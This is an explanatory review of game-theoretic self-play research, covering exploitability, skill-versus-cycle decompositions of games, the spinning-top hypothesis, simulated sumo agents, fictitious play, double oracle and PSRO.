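Exploitability covers every possible opponent, including those that nobody has trained. In a symmetric zero-sum game, where equal players average zero, it is the expected payoff of the best response to a policy π:

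exploitability(π) = max over π′ of u(π′, π)

Here u(π′, π) is the average payoff to an opponent using policy π′ against π. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20% has an exploitability of 0.3, and a player who uses the equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0. If the two sides have different roles, researchers average over both roles.

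To calculate exploitability exactly, a program freezes the policy and works backwards from the end of the game, choosing the opponent's best action at each decision. If the game has hidden information, the opponent must choose the same action in all situations it cannot tell apart. The calculation must cover the whole game tree, which quickly becomes too large. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes it as barely feasible for a form of two-player poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points. A version without betting limits has about 10¹⁶⁰.

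The exact calculation can take too much computing power even on small boards. For a version of Hex with hidden moves, *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) could run it only on a 3×3 board. Faster software has made it practical for some larger games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) released exact calculations for five large games and used them to compare algorithms over 7,000 training runs. Specialised methods based on game theory did no better than ordinary policy-gradient methods.

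In larger games, researchers train an attacker against the frozen policy. The best response does at least as well as any attacker, so the attacker's true average payoff is a lower bound on exploitability. If wins count as +1 and losses as −1, agent 1's 80% win rate against agent 4 means that agent 4's exploitability is at least 0.6. A trained attacker might raise that bound, but if it doesn't, agent 4 may still be vulnerable to a better attacker.

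Timbers and colleagues tested their attacker in games where they could calculate exploitability exactly. In Leduc poker, a small poker game, it won an average of 2.23 per game against an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which was 93% of the agent's exploitability. A strong conventional opponent won only 0.72, so ordinary matches had greatly understated the agent's weakness. The agent was slightly more exploitable than a player choosing at random.

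The bound can also be loose. In a larger poker game, the same attacker found 99% of the exploitability of a random player but only 69% for a player who always calls. An older method with built-in poker knowledge found 65% and 99%, respectively. It helps to use several attackers and keep the best result, as *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) does with three. The choice of attacker can also affect comparisons between agents. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), two kinds of trained agent seemed less exploitable than one that imitated human play when the attackers had few samples to learn from. The advantage was less clear against the strongest attackers found.

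Exploitability, even when computed exactly, does not fully describe a player's strength. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs to start winning.

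## Cycles, and why skilled play may contain fewer of them

Most competitive games reward skill but also contain cycles. A chess master beats nearly every beginner, but among three club players of similar strength, A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. In 2019, Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game, where both players have the same options, is the sum of a skill part and a cyclic part. Self-play improves agents in the skill part, but in the cyclic part they can rotate through the same strategies forever. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that cycles are common among middling players and rare among the best. If so, self-play should become more reliable as agents get stronger. The evidence points that way, but much of it depends on which players the researchers sampled.

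### Splitting a game into skill and cycles

Let φ(v, w) be the margin by which agent v beats agent w, for example v's chance of winning minus its chance of losing. Swapping the agents reverses the sign, so φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). This holds for turn-based games such as chess if each pair of agents plays twice and swaps sides.

Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if every agent has a rating f and the margin is simply the difference between two ratings:

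φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

They call a game cyclic if every agent's margins average zero over all opponents, so that its losses cancel out its wins.

The transitive and cyclic parts can be separated by giving each agent a rating equal to its average margin against all agents in the set, counting its margin against itself as zero. For any two agents, the transitive part is the difference between their ratings, and the cyclic part is what remains of the actual margin after subtracting that difference.

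Suppose A beats B by 0.6, B beats C by 0.6 and C beats A by 0.2. With no draws, these margins correspond to win rates of 80%, 80% and 60%.

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | Rating (row average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.133 |
| B | −0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | 0 |
| C | +0.2 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.133 |

The ratings predict that A beats B by 0.133, B beats C by 0.133, and A beats C by 0.267. Subtracting these predictions from the real margins leaves 0.467 for A against B, 0.467 for B against C, and −0.2 − 0.267 = −0.467 for A against C. This remainder is a pure cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 0.467, which is three and a half times the gap between neighbouring ratings. Ranking the agents by rating would put A first and C last, even though C beats A.

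The method works for any set of agents. Ratings average zero because each margin enters the total twice with opposite signs. The rating differences therefore have the same row averages as the margins, so the remainder has row averages of zero, which is the definition of a cyclic game. Like Elo ratings, these ratings depend on which agents are in the set. For example, adding a second copy of C would put B in first place.

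A game can have a cyclic part even when its agents don't form a cycle. Suppose player 1 beats players 2 and 3 by 0.1 each, while player 2 beats player 3 by 0.9. Player 1 beats everyone, so there is no cycle. But the row averages are 0.067, 0.267 and −0.333, which put player 2 on top and leave a cyclic part of 0.3. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show that Elo ratings misrank players in the same way in games of this kind. They propose giving each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency c. The logarithm of the odds that player i beats player j is cᵢcⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ). A more consistent player wins more reliably against weaker opponents and loses more reliably to stronger ones. With both numbers, the method ranks the three players correctly.

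### Why self-play climbs in one part and circles in the other

In a transitive game, an agent that beats its predecessor must have a higher rating, so it also beats every opponent that its predecessor beat. The direction of improvement is the same against every opponent, so in principle an agent could train against one fixed opponent forever.

An agent that has become much stronger than its opponent already wins nearly every game, so it has almost nothing left to learn from that opponent. Self-play avoids this by supplying evenly matched opponents.

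The disc game shows what happens without a transitive part. Each agent is a point in a disc, with coordinates (v₁, v₂), and the margin between two agents is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

This equals the product of the two points' distances from the centre and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to w. An agent therefore beats every agent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to every agent less than half a turn clockwise. Three agents evenly spaced at the same distance from the centre form a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

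Suppose an agent at v trains against a copy of itself. The direction that raises its margin fastest is (v₂, −v₁), at right angles to the line from the centre. If it takes small steps, the agent moves clockwise around the disc without getting closer to the centre. The agent at the centre draws with everyone and is the game's equilibrium. Each version of the training agent beats the one before. Each also beats the starting agent during the first half-turn but loses to it during the second, and after a full turn the agent is back where it began.

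Most real games combine a transitive part and a cyclic part. Adding a transitive part to the disc game is like giving each agent a height as well as a position, so that self-play climbs a spiral staircase. If the staircase is steep, a new agent is high enough to beat all its ancestors, but if it is shallow and wide, the agent may lose to an ancestor lower down on the other side. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) write in *A-PSRO* that learning methods that follow the steepest direction of improvement often stagnate in the cyclic part for this reason.

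Balduzzi and colleagues note that cycles often arise when players move at the same time or have hidden information, as in rock-paper-scissors, poker and the video game StarCraft. Games such as chess and Go also have cycles, but these cannot include a perfect player. In a finite game without chance or hidden information, some strategy at least breaks even against every opponent over a pair of games with sides swapped. That strategy cannot belong to a cycle, because every member of a cycle loses to another. The harder question is whether cycles also become rarer among strong players who still make mistakes.

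### The spinning top

Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that cycles become less common as players improve, at least in the games people like to play. Such games need to give players a sense of progress, so practice should help them beat less experienced opponents. The games also need several styles of play that are about equally good on average but have different strengths and weaknesses. An opening in chess or Go, for example, may work well against some openings and badly against others. Among intermediate players, these differences in style create many cycles. Among experts, the team argues, the result depends more on skill and less on style.

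The number of cycles should also shrink at the lowest skill levels, because few strategies lose to every other strategy. If height stands for skill and width for the number of cycles, the game is shaped like a spinning top, with a wide middle and narrow ends. Czarnecki and colleagues call games with this shape Games of Skill.

To measure the width, they introduced a method called Nash clustering:

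1. Collect a set of strategies and record how each does against every other.
2. Find the Nash equilibrium of this set, treating each strategy as an option that a player can choose with some probability.
3. Put every strategy that has a positive probability in the equilibrium into the first cluster.
4. Remove that cluster and repeat the process with the remaining strategies until none are left.

In the example above, the equilibrium plays A three times in seven, B once in seven and C three times in seven, so all three strategies belong to one cluster. If A had beaten C, it would have beaten both other strategies and formed its own cluster, with B and then C forming the next two. Cycles therefore produce larger clusters than a transitive game, in which each strategy forms its own.

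Each cluster as a whole does at least as well as any later cluster, but individual members can lose to strategies in later clusters. Suppose a fourth strategy, D, beats B by 0.2 and loses to A and C by 0.2. D loses on average to the equilibrium mixture of A, B and C, so it goes into the second cluster even though it beats one member of the first.

Czarnecki and colleagues also counted cycles of three strategies directly. Counting the three-strategy cycles that pass through each strategy takes only a few matrix multiplications, whereas finding the longest cycle in a large table of results is intractable in general.

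### Cycles of astronomical length

The paper's main theorem shows that many games contain enormous cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues call a game n-bit communicative if each player can send n bits of information to the other through its moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. A free choice between two moves sends one bit. Rock-paper-scissors allows zero bits, because a player's only move settles the result.

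According to the theorem, an n-bit communicative game can reproduce any table of wins and losses among 2ⁿ players, rounded down to a whole number. In other words, the game contains a set of strategies that beat and lose to one another exactly as the table prescribes. The proof constructs these strategies:

1. Every strategy has its own number and a copy of the same table.
2. In its opening moves, each strategy spells out its number in code.
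3. It reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves and looks up the pair in the table.
4. The two strategies then play out the result that the table prescribes, with the loser cooperating in its own defeat.

The table can make strategy 2 beat strategy 1, strategy 3 beat strategy 2, and so on, with strategy 1 beating the last. The game then has a cycle of 2ⁿ strategies.

Tic-tac-toe is 5.58-bit communicative, which is enough to reproduce any table of results among 47 players. For Go, Czarnecki and colleagues divide the board's 361 points into two halves of 180, with one point left in the middle. Each player fills its own half and sends a message through the order in which it places its stones. The 180! possible orders can encode more than 1,000 bits. Black then resigns if the table assigns it a loss, or plays on the middle point if the table assigns it a win. Go therefore has a cycle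 of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In ten minutes of StarCraft, Dota or Quake, players who can make 60 harmless movements a second can send at least 36,000 bits.

The strategies in these cycles deliberately lose to some opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues concede that people are unlikely to play this way. An agent that learns from wins and losses also has a reason not to, since it could score more by trying to beat those opponents. In practice, the theorem means that no training method can deal with cycles by collecting every possible counter-strategy. But it does not show that self-play will encounter these cycles, or that cycles become rarer at the highest skill levels.

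To look for that decline in tic-tac-toe, Czarnecki and colleagues recalculated how many bits players could send if they searched a fixed number of moves ahead. The lower limit on cycle length fell rapidly as the search got deeper. This result covers every strategy of this kind, not just a sample. However, a deeper search also determines more of a player's moves, which leaves fewer free choices for sending a code. The result shows that strong players have less room for these artificial cycles, but cycles that arise from real differences in style could behave differently.

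### How many opponents are enough

The width of the top affects how many opponents an agent needs in training. Czarnecki and colleagues first consider an idealised game whose strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within layers. Training keeps a fixed number of strategies and repeatedly replaces one with a new strategy that beats all the current ones.

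The newcomer cannot come from a layer below that of the strongest member. It may come from the same layer until the population contains that whole layer. No strategy in the layer can then beat all the members, so the next newcomer must come from above. Training therefore keeps making progress if the population is at least as large as the layer it has to get through. A population that starts below the widest layer must be as large as that layer. In a game without cycles, each layer contains one strategy, so a single opponent is enough, as in ordinary self-play.

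Real games lack such neat layers, so a second theorem uses Nash clusters instead. If the population contains a whole cluster, any strategy that beats every member must belong to a higher cluster. The cluster's equilibrium mixture at least draws on average against any strategy from the same cluster or a lower one, so no such strategy can beat every member.

These theorems explain why a varied population can help, but they don't give a practical size for it. Finding the size of the widest layer would require searching the whole game, which would also solve the game. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, add that a population containing one whole cluster is guaranteed only its next improvement. It may not contain all of the next cluster, so it could still get stuck later.

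By the same argument, an agent that starts out strong should need fewer opponents, because there are fewer cycles at its level of skill. Czarnecki and colleagues mention look-ahead search and imitation of human games as ways to get such a start.

### The experiment with nine games

Czarnecki and colleagues tested the hypothesis on StarCraft II and eight small board games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, and Go and Quoridor, each on 3×3 and 4×4 boards.

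Even tic-tac-toe has about 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that behave differently, so the researchers had to sample them. For each board game, they created 2,000 computer players. Most searched between zero and nine moves ahead and chose at random when the search did not decide the move. Others estimated the value of moves by simulating 10, 100 or 1,000 continuations. The sample also included 900 players that searched for ways to lose, so that it would cover very weak play. After the researchers removed players with identical results, about 1,000 remained for a typical game. For StarCraft II, they used the results of 900 agents from AlphaStar's training.

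All nine games had the predicted shape, with the largest Nash clusters at middling strength and smaller ones at both ends. The clusters did not always shrink to a single strategy, since even the strongest players on the 3×3 Go board formed a cluster with several members.

The team then simulated learning with populations of different sizes. The program moved from one sampled player to another using the table of results, so it needed no neural networks. It began with the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with a player that beat the population on average. If several players qualified, it chose the weakest, to imitate a learner that improves in small steps.

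Small populations cycled in all nine games. Larger populations became stronger before getting stuck in a cycle, and those above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost every experiment. This broadly agrees with the theorems, although they require a newcomer to beat every member of the population, while the simulation required it only to win on average.

Some artificial games behaved differently:

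- In the Elo game, where ratings alone determine the results, a population of one was enough.
- In the disc game, populations of every size kept circling.
- In Colonel Blotto, the clusters kept growing as strength increased. With ten units to divide among five fields, a player who places 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 units can arrange them in 120 ways. No field differs from any other, so a player has to choose unpredictably among the arrangements to avoid a counter-strategy.
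- Kuhn poker, a tiny poker game with three cards, resembled Blotto.

These cases show that the method does not find a spinning top in every game. Czarnecki and colleagues' explanation is that people invented these games for study, not enjoyment. Another possible explanation is that the games involve hidden or simultaneous choices, since the best players of Blotto and poker have to be unpredictable. Full-sized poker is popular and also rewards unpredictability, so it would have been a harder test of the hypothesis than the small board games.

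### Does the shape come from the games or the samples?

Most of the sampled board-game players used the same kind of search and differed only in depth and in their random choices, so they did not represent all possible strategies. Tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves, so a player that searches nine moves ahead plays perfectly. The narrow end of the spinning top is therefore weak evidence about strong players who have different styles and still make mistakes. On the other hand, when a set of strategies has several equilibria, Czarnecki and colleagues use the most evenly spread one. They note that this can make the clusters near the top larger than necessary, which would understate the narrowing.

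The StarCraft sample is also biased. Its shape is a spinning top with a narrow bottom, although a cone with a wide base might be expected because none of AlphaStar's agents tried to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues attribute the narrow bottom to the order of training. Each new agent trained to beat the earlier ones, but the earliest agents never trained against the later ones and so lost to nearly every other agent. Cycles appeared later, when training added agents designed to exploit others. The researchers warn that the shape describes AlphaStar's agents and not necessarily StarCraft itself.

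A random model in the same paper raises a more general problem, because it produces a spinning top even though style matters equally at every skill level. Each strategy gets a random skill level, and the margin between two strategies is their difference in skill plus a random number for that pair, which represents style. These random numbers are just as large between experts as between average players. Most strategies have similar, middling skill, so the random numbers often decide who wins between them, which creates cycles. The few very strong strategies are further apart in skill, so they form fewer cycles.

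Czarnecki and colleagues present the model as a simple example of a Game of Skill. The model can produce a spinning top without the mechanism they propose for real games, in which style matters less as players improve. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare groups of players at different skill levels, with the same number of players and equally small skill gaps within each group.

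### Human chess and xiangqi

Sanjaya and colleagues studied games between people rather than computer players, pointing out that the two may have different styles even when their strength is similar. They took the games from two online chess servers, sampling 120,000 a month from the larger one, Lichess. They grouped the players into narrow ranges of Elo rating and treated each range as a single strategy.

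The results again had the shape of a spinning top. Both the size of the Nash clusters and the number of three-strategy cycles peaked at ratings of about 1,300 to 1,700. These were also the most common ratings. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that players get stuck there because they must learn to handle many different counter-strategies. In a simulation like the one Czarnecki and colleagues ran, learning stopped circling when the population had at least 50 members.

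This is a weak test of the hypothesis, because grouping players by rating averages out the individual styles that are supposed to cause cycles. A cycle in these data might mean that players rated about 1,500 do well against those rated 1,450, who do well against those rated 1,400, who do well against the first group. The researchers also filled in the result that Elo predicted when two groups had never met, and Elo predictions cannot contain cycles. Such gaps are most likely at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players, so the method could make both ends look narrower.

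In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach to more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and also found the most cycles at middling ratings. Their data set is far smaller, and they too used Elo to fill in missing results, so the same objections apply more strongly.

The xiangqi study also looked for a cycle in self-play. The researchers compared three versions, labelled black, red and blue, from one training run of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play method for board games. They report that black beat red 62% of the time and red beat blue 54% of the time. For the last pairing, the paper gives red a 63% win rate against black, which contradicts the first figure. The researchers probably meant that blue beat black, which would complete the cycle. Each pair played at least 100 games, but if red and blue played only about 100, red's 54% win rate could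 easily be luck. The results therefore suggest a cycle but do not establish one.

Bertrand and colleagues studied individual players instead of rating groups. They applied their strength-and-consistency method to 4.7 million online chess games between highly rated players and 1.7 million StarCraft tournament games. To reduce the effect of luck, they kept only pairs of players who had met many times. With more than 80 games per pair, the main pattern in the chess results was fully transitive. StarCraft looked largely transitive, but less so than chess, even with more than 200 games per pair.

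These findings, which reflect the play styles of real people, fit the idea that strong players form few cycles. But the study did not compare experts with intermediate players, so it cannot show that the number of cycles falls as skill rises. It also did not account for which of StarCraft's three factions each person used, and some cycles may depend on that choice.

*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, a 2023 study of rating methods, cites the spinning top as a good description of many real games.

 

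### Similar players form hierarchies

Experts might also form few cycles because they play alike. In later theoretical work, *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, Cebra and Strang (2024) show that groups of similar competitors tend towards a perfect hierarchy, with no cycles. This requires that small changes in a competitor cause only small, smooth changes in its results.

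This happens for the same reason that a small piece of a curved surface looks flat. Within a group of similar agents, the margin between two agents depends almost entirely on how far apart they are along a single slope, which acts as a rating. If the agents differ by a small amount ε, the rating differences are roughly proportional to ε and the cyclic part to ε². Making the agents ten times more alike shrinks the rating differences tenfold and the cyclic part a hundredfold. However, cycles can persist even among very similar agents at a point where the slope is zero, as it can be at an equilibrium.

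Experts may therefore form a clear hierarchy because they play alike, not because skill itself removes cycles. If so, a strong player with an unusual style could still introduce cycles.

The same mathematics explains why self-play can look successful even when it is cycling. The disc game is cyclic as a whole, but within any small region away from the centre, the agents have a clear order, with those further clockwise beating those behind them. Successive versions of a self-play agent are usually similar, so they tend to form a clear ranking whether the agent is improving overall or cycling, and only games against much older versions can reveal the difference.

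## Sumo agents and the choice of past opponents

If an agent's cycling shows up only in games against much older versions of itself, it seems sensible to train against those versions too. Bansal and colleagues tried this in 2017 with simulated wrestlers. Old opponents helped, but how many worked best depended on the wrestler's body. Game theorists had studied the same choice since the 1950s, and their results show what training against past opponents can guarantee.

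### Two bodies and four contests

The agents have simulated bodies with weight and joints. The ant has four legs and eight motorised joints. The humanoid has 17 motorised joints and must learn to stand before it can do anything else. At every time step, the policy sets the force at each motorised joint based on the agent's own joints and speeds, the contact forces on its body, and its opponent's position and posture.

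Pairs of agents played four games:

- In Run to Goal, the agents start face to face, and the first to reach the goal behind its opponent wins.
- In You Shall Not Pass, one agent tries to get across and the other tries to block it without falling over.
- In Sumo, an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of a round ring.
- In Kick and Defend, one agent takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal.

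An agent gained 1,000 points for a win and lost 1,000 for a defeat. In Run to Goal and Sumo, both agents also lost 1,000 for a draw, so a wrestler that held out for a draw scored no better than one that was defeated. These two games are therefore not strictly zero-sum. A successful goalkeeper gained 500 extra points for touching the ball and another 500 for staying on its feet, because these bonuses made the saves look more realistic.

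### A reward for movement that fades away

A humanoid with random weights has almost no chance of winning by accident, so at first the result of the game teaches it very little. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with a second reward for basic movement, which they gradually withdrew. In Sumo, this reward favoured standing up and staying near the centre of the ring. The total reward at time step t was

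rₜ = αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ) × R at the last step, and αₜsₜ at every earlier step

Here sₜ is the movement reward, R is the result of the game, and αₜ is a weight that falls steadily to 0. It reached 0 after 500 training iterations, or 1,000 in Kick and Defend. The movement reward therefore lasted for about 10–15% of training, and after that the reward depended only on the result of the game.

The researchers also trained agents that kept the movement reward throughout training, to see what it contributed. In Sumo, these agents learned to stand and move towards the centre but little else. In Kick and Defend, goalkeepers stayed upright without defending, and kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. Agents whose movement reward had faded clearly beat those that kept it.

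The agents needed the movement reward at the start, but it did not teach them to fight. The comparison doesn't prove that an improving opponent taught them, because both groups had one. Training agents with a fading reward against a fixed opponent would have tested that.

### What the agents learned

In Sumo, humanoids learned to hold a stable fighting stance and knock opponents over with their heads. In another run, one agent charged and its opponent tried to trick it by stepping aside at the edge of the ring. In You Shall Not Pass, blockers raised an arm, and runners eventually learned to duck under it. Kickers moved quickly from side to side near the ball to mislead the goalkeeper. In Run to Goal, ants used their legs to topple each other.

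The agents received no reward specifically for any of these moves. Ducking counters a raised arm and sidestepping counters a charge, so each pair looks like one step of strategy escalation. Some of the skill was also useful outside the contests, since a sumo-trained agent could stay upright in simulated wind. But different random starting weights often led to different behaviour, and the examples do not form a repeatable sequence like the phases of hide-and-seek.

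### How far back to look for opponents

In Run to Goal, when the ants trained against only the latest version of their opponent, one became much better early on and the other never caught up. This fits the earlier arithmetic on matched opponents. Training became more stable when each agent instead faced randomly chosen older versions of its opponent.

Bansal and colleagues then tested how much history to use in Sumo. If the latest version of the opponent is number v, their method picks a version at random between δv and v. With δ = 1, the opponent is always the latest version. With δ = 0.5, it comes from the most recent half of training, and with δ = 0, from the whole of it. They trained agents with four values of δ and then played them against each other:

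| Training opponents | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Most recent fifth | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

The remaining games were draws. For humanoids, the most recent half of history was best by a wide margin. Using the whole history led to about as many losses as using only the latest version, but more wins. For ants, the whole history was best, and the other three settings were almost equal.

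Bansal and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the agents' bodies. An untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so an agent learns almost nothing by beating it. An untrained ant can still be a reasonable opponent in a small ring. Old versions are therefore useful opponents only while they can still compete.

The win rates are fairly precise because each averages many games between versions saved late in training. But the researchers compared only one trained agent per setting, and results can vary a lot between runs. The experiment shows that the choice of opponents can matter greatly, but it is weaker evidence that half the history is the right amount for humanoids.

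### Overfitting to one opponent

Even with stored past versions as opponents, some agents that trained for a very long time did well against the opponents they knew but poorly against opponents from a run with different random starting weights. Their win rates during training also oscillated as each side adjusted to the other's latest changes. Since past versions from a single run may share the same weaknesses, Bansal and colleagues trained three policies together. In each game, a policy faced a current or earlier version of a randomly chosen member of the group. They then played the best of the three against the best of three policies that had each trained alone. The group-trained policy was significantly better for humanoids but about equal for ants, perhaps because ants develop much the same style in every run.

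Agents can also overfit to the arena. Kickers that always trained with the ball in the same place failed when it started elsewhere, but those that trained with widely varied positions from the start never learned to kick. Gradually increasing the variation solved both problems.

### Adapting between rounds

An agent that cannot prepare for every opponent may still adapt to the one it meets. Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2017). They built RoboSumo, a sumo game for three kinds of many-legged robot called Ant, Bug and Spider, and made the Ant and the Spider heavier until none of the three had an advantage. Two agents play many rounds against each other, and both can update their policies between rounds.

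The researchers used meta-learning, which trains an agent to learn quickly. Let Lᵢ be the agent's expected loss against version i of its opponent, where a lower loss means a higher reward. The agent begins with weights θ and adjusts them after playing version i:

φ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

Training adjusts θ and the step size α so that the new weights, φ, do well against version i + 1. The agent therefore learns to use games against the opponent's current version to prepare for the next one. The experiments used three such steps per update.

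In the main test, the opponent switched after each round to a later saved version that had played 90 more games of self-play, while the agent got only three games per round. In most cases, the meta-learning agents raised their win rates within about 100 games. Agents that did not adapt, or that continued ordinary training, often got worse.

With more than 50 games per round, however, ordinary training could keep up with the opponents, while the meta-learning agents did no better than before. Al-Shedivat and colleagues think the fixed three-step update helped when there was little data but limited what the agents could learn from more.

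The opponents in this test followed a path recorded in advance and did not respond to the agent, so the test measured how well an agent could keep up with them, not whether two agents made each other improve. In a separate test, both sides could adapt. The researchers started with 1,050 agents and, over ten generations, removed the losers of matches and copied the winners. Meta-learning agents came to dominate the population. This suggests that the ability to adapt is itself an advantage, though only over the other methods in that population.

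### Fictitious play

Choosing opponents at random from throughout training resembles fictitious play, a method George Brown published in 1951. In fictitious play, each player assumes the opponent chooses moves with the same frequencies as in the past, and plays the best response to those frequencies.

In rock-paper-scissors, players who answer only the opponent's last move cycle forever. If both players instead use fictitious play, begin with rock, and break ties by preferring rock to paper and paper to scissors, they play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) shows that after 9k² rounds, each player has chosen rock 3k² − 2k times, paper 3k² times and scissors 3k² + 2k times.

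| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.0022 |

The average approaches the equilibrium of one third each. Its exploitability at these points is 2/(9k), so it takes 100 times as many rounds to reduce it tenfold. The latest policy does not improve. At round 90,000, each player has just chosen scissors 599 times in a row, and an opponent who knew this could win every game with rock. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves that the moves also keep cycling in larger games of this type.

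Players who answer only the last move also play each move a third of the time on average, but only because rock-paper-scissors is symmetrical. If a win with rock counts double, the equilibrium becomes 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. Players who answer only the last move still go round the same cycle and play each move a third of the time, so always playing rock against that mixture would earn an average of one third of a point per game. In fictitious play, the average moves towards the new equilibrium.

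*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) describes a proof by Julia Robinson, also from 1951, that the averages approach an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) starts with rock-paper-scissors and builds larger games in which this convergence is arbitrarily slow. The guarantee does not extend to games that are not zero-sum. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts that in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found such a game, a variant of rock-paper-scissors, in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium.

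The guarantee applies to the average policy, not the newest one, and this limit is important for self-play agents. Neural networks are hard to average directly, but a program can get the same effect by storing every version and choosing one at random for each game. Training usually produces a single final agent instead. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (Zhong, Zhou and Peng, 2020) makes this point about the sumo agents' random choice of past opponents. But a sumo policy changes in small steps and can act randomly, so it need not swing between extremes as the players in the example do.

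Zhong and colleagues proposed training several pairs of agents at once, with each agent facing whichever current opponent in the group was hardest for it. In RoboSumo with ants, groups of four or eight pairs earned higher Elo ratings than agents that trained against their latest, best or randomly chosen past version. Each agent got the same amount of experience, so a group of four took about 4.5 times as long to train as a single agent. The researchers ran each group size only twice. In a small football game, random past opponents led to the slowest learning, which the researchers attribute to the many games against weak opponents. This agrees with the humanoid results in Sumo.

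### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past move the same weight. The double oracle method, which dates from 2003, instead works out which stored strategies matter:

1. Start with a small set of strategies for each player.
2. Find the equilibrium of the game in which players may use only those strategies.
3. For each player, find the best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, searching all the strategies in the full game.
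4. Add these responses to the sets and repeat until no response does better than the current mixture.

Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start with only rock. The best response is paper, so each adds it. With only rock and paper available, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so each player adds scissors. With all three available, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time. No response can beat that, so the method stops.

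This took two additions, whereas fictitious play only approached the equilibrium after thousands of rounds. But the method had to collect every strategy in the game, which would be impossible in Go or StarCraft. It is practical only if a good mixture needs a small fraction of the possible strategies. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that this is true of many games.

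Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) extends double oracle to games too large for an exact search. It stores trained policies as its strategies, plays them against each other to estimate a table of results, and uses the table to decide how often each should serve as an opponent. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy against that mixture. This policy is only an approximate best response, so PSRO loses double oracle's guarantee of reaching an equilibrium.

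Several older methods are special cases of PSRO that differ only in how they weight the stored policies:

| Weights on stored policies | Method | Result in rock-paper-scissors |
|---|---|---|
| All on the newest | Iterated best response | Cycles forever |
| Equal | Fictitious play | The average approaches equilibrium |
| Equilibrium of the stored policies | Double oracle | Reaches equilibrium once all three are stored |

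An equilibrium may give some stored policies a weight of zero, in which case the new policy never learns to play against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy at least a small chance of being the opponent.

"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" measured overfitting with a game of laser tag on a grid, in which an agent scores a point for hitting the other twice with a beam. Pairs of agents trained together in separate runs, then played with agents from other runs. On the smallest map, agents that had trained together scored a total of 30.4 points a game, while mixed pairs scored 20.0, a loss of 34%. On the largest map, the loss was 72%. A faster, approximate version of PSRO reduced these losses to 5.5% and 15%. The agents had learned the game but had also adapted to their training partners' habits, and training with more varied partners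 reduced this overfitting.

In Leduc poker, PSRO reduced exploitability faster at first than a neural version of fictitious play, but the fictitious-play agents ended up less exploitable. PSRO's agents were better at punishing the mistakes of fixed, weaker players, so they won more against them. An agent can therefore get better at beating a range of opponents without becoming the least exploitable.

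### Training on strengths instead of weaknesses

Balduzzi and colleagues noticed that double oracle may stop while there is still something to learn. For example, if weak versions of rock, paper and scissors win their usual matchups only 55% of the time, playing each one third of the time is already an equilibrium, so the method adds no more strategies. A version of rock that won 90% of its games against scissors would still do much better against a player who relied on scissors.

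The rectified Nash response instead trains each policy with positive weight in the equilibrium only against opponents it already beats or ties. For example, a weak version of rock trains against scissors and becomes a stronger version of rock.

Training each policy against the opponents that beat it can make the policies more alike. Rock loses to paper, so training it against paper would make it more like scissors. In the same way, paper would become more like rock, and scissors more like paper. Balduzzi and colleagues show that in the disc game this moves all three towards the centre, where the styles are less distinct, while training each policy against the opponents it beats moves them outwards.

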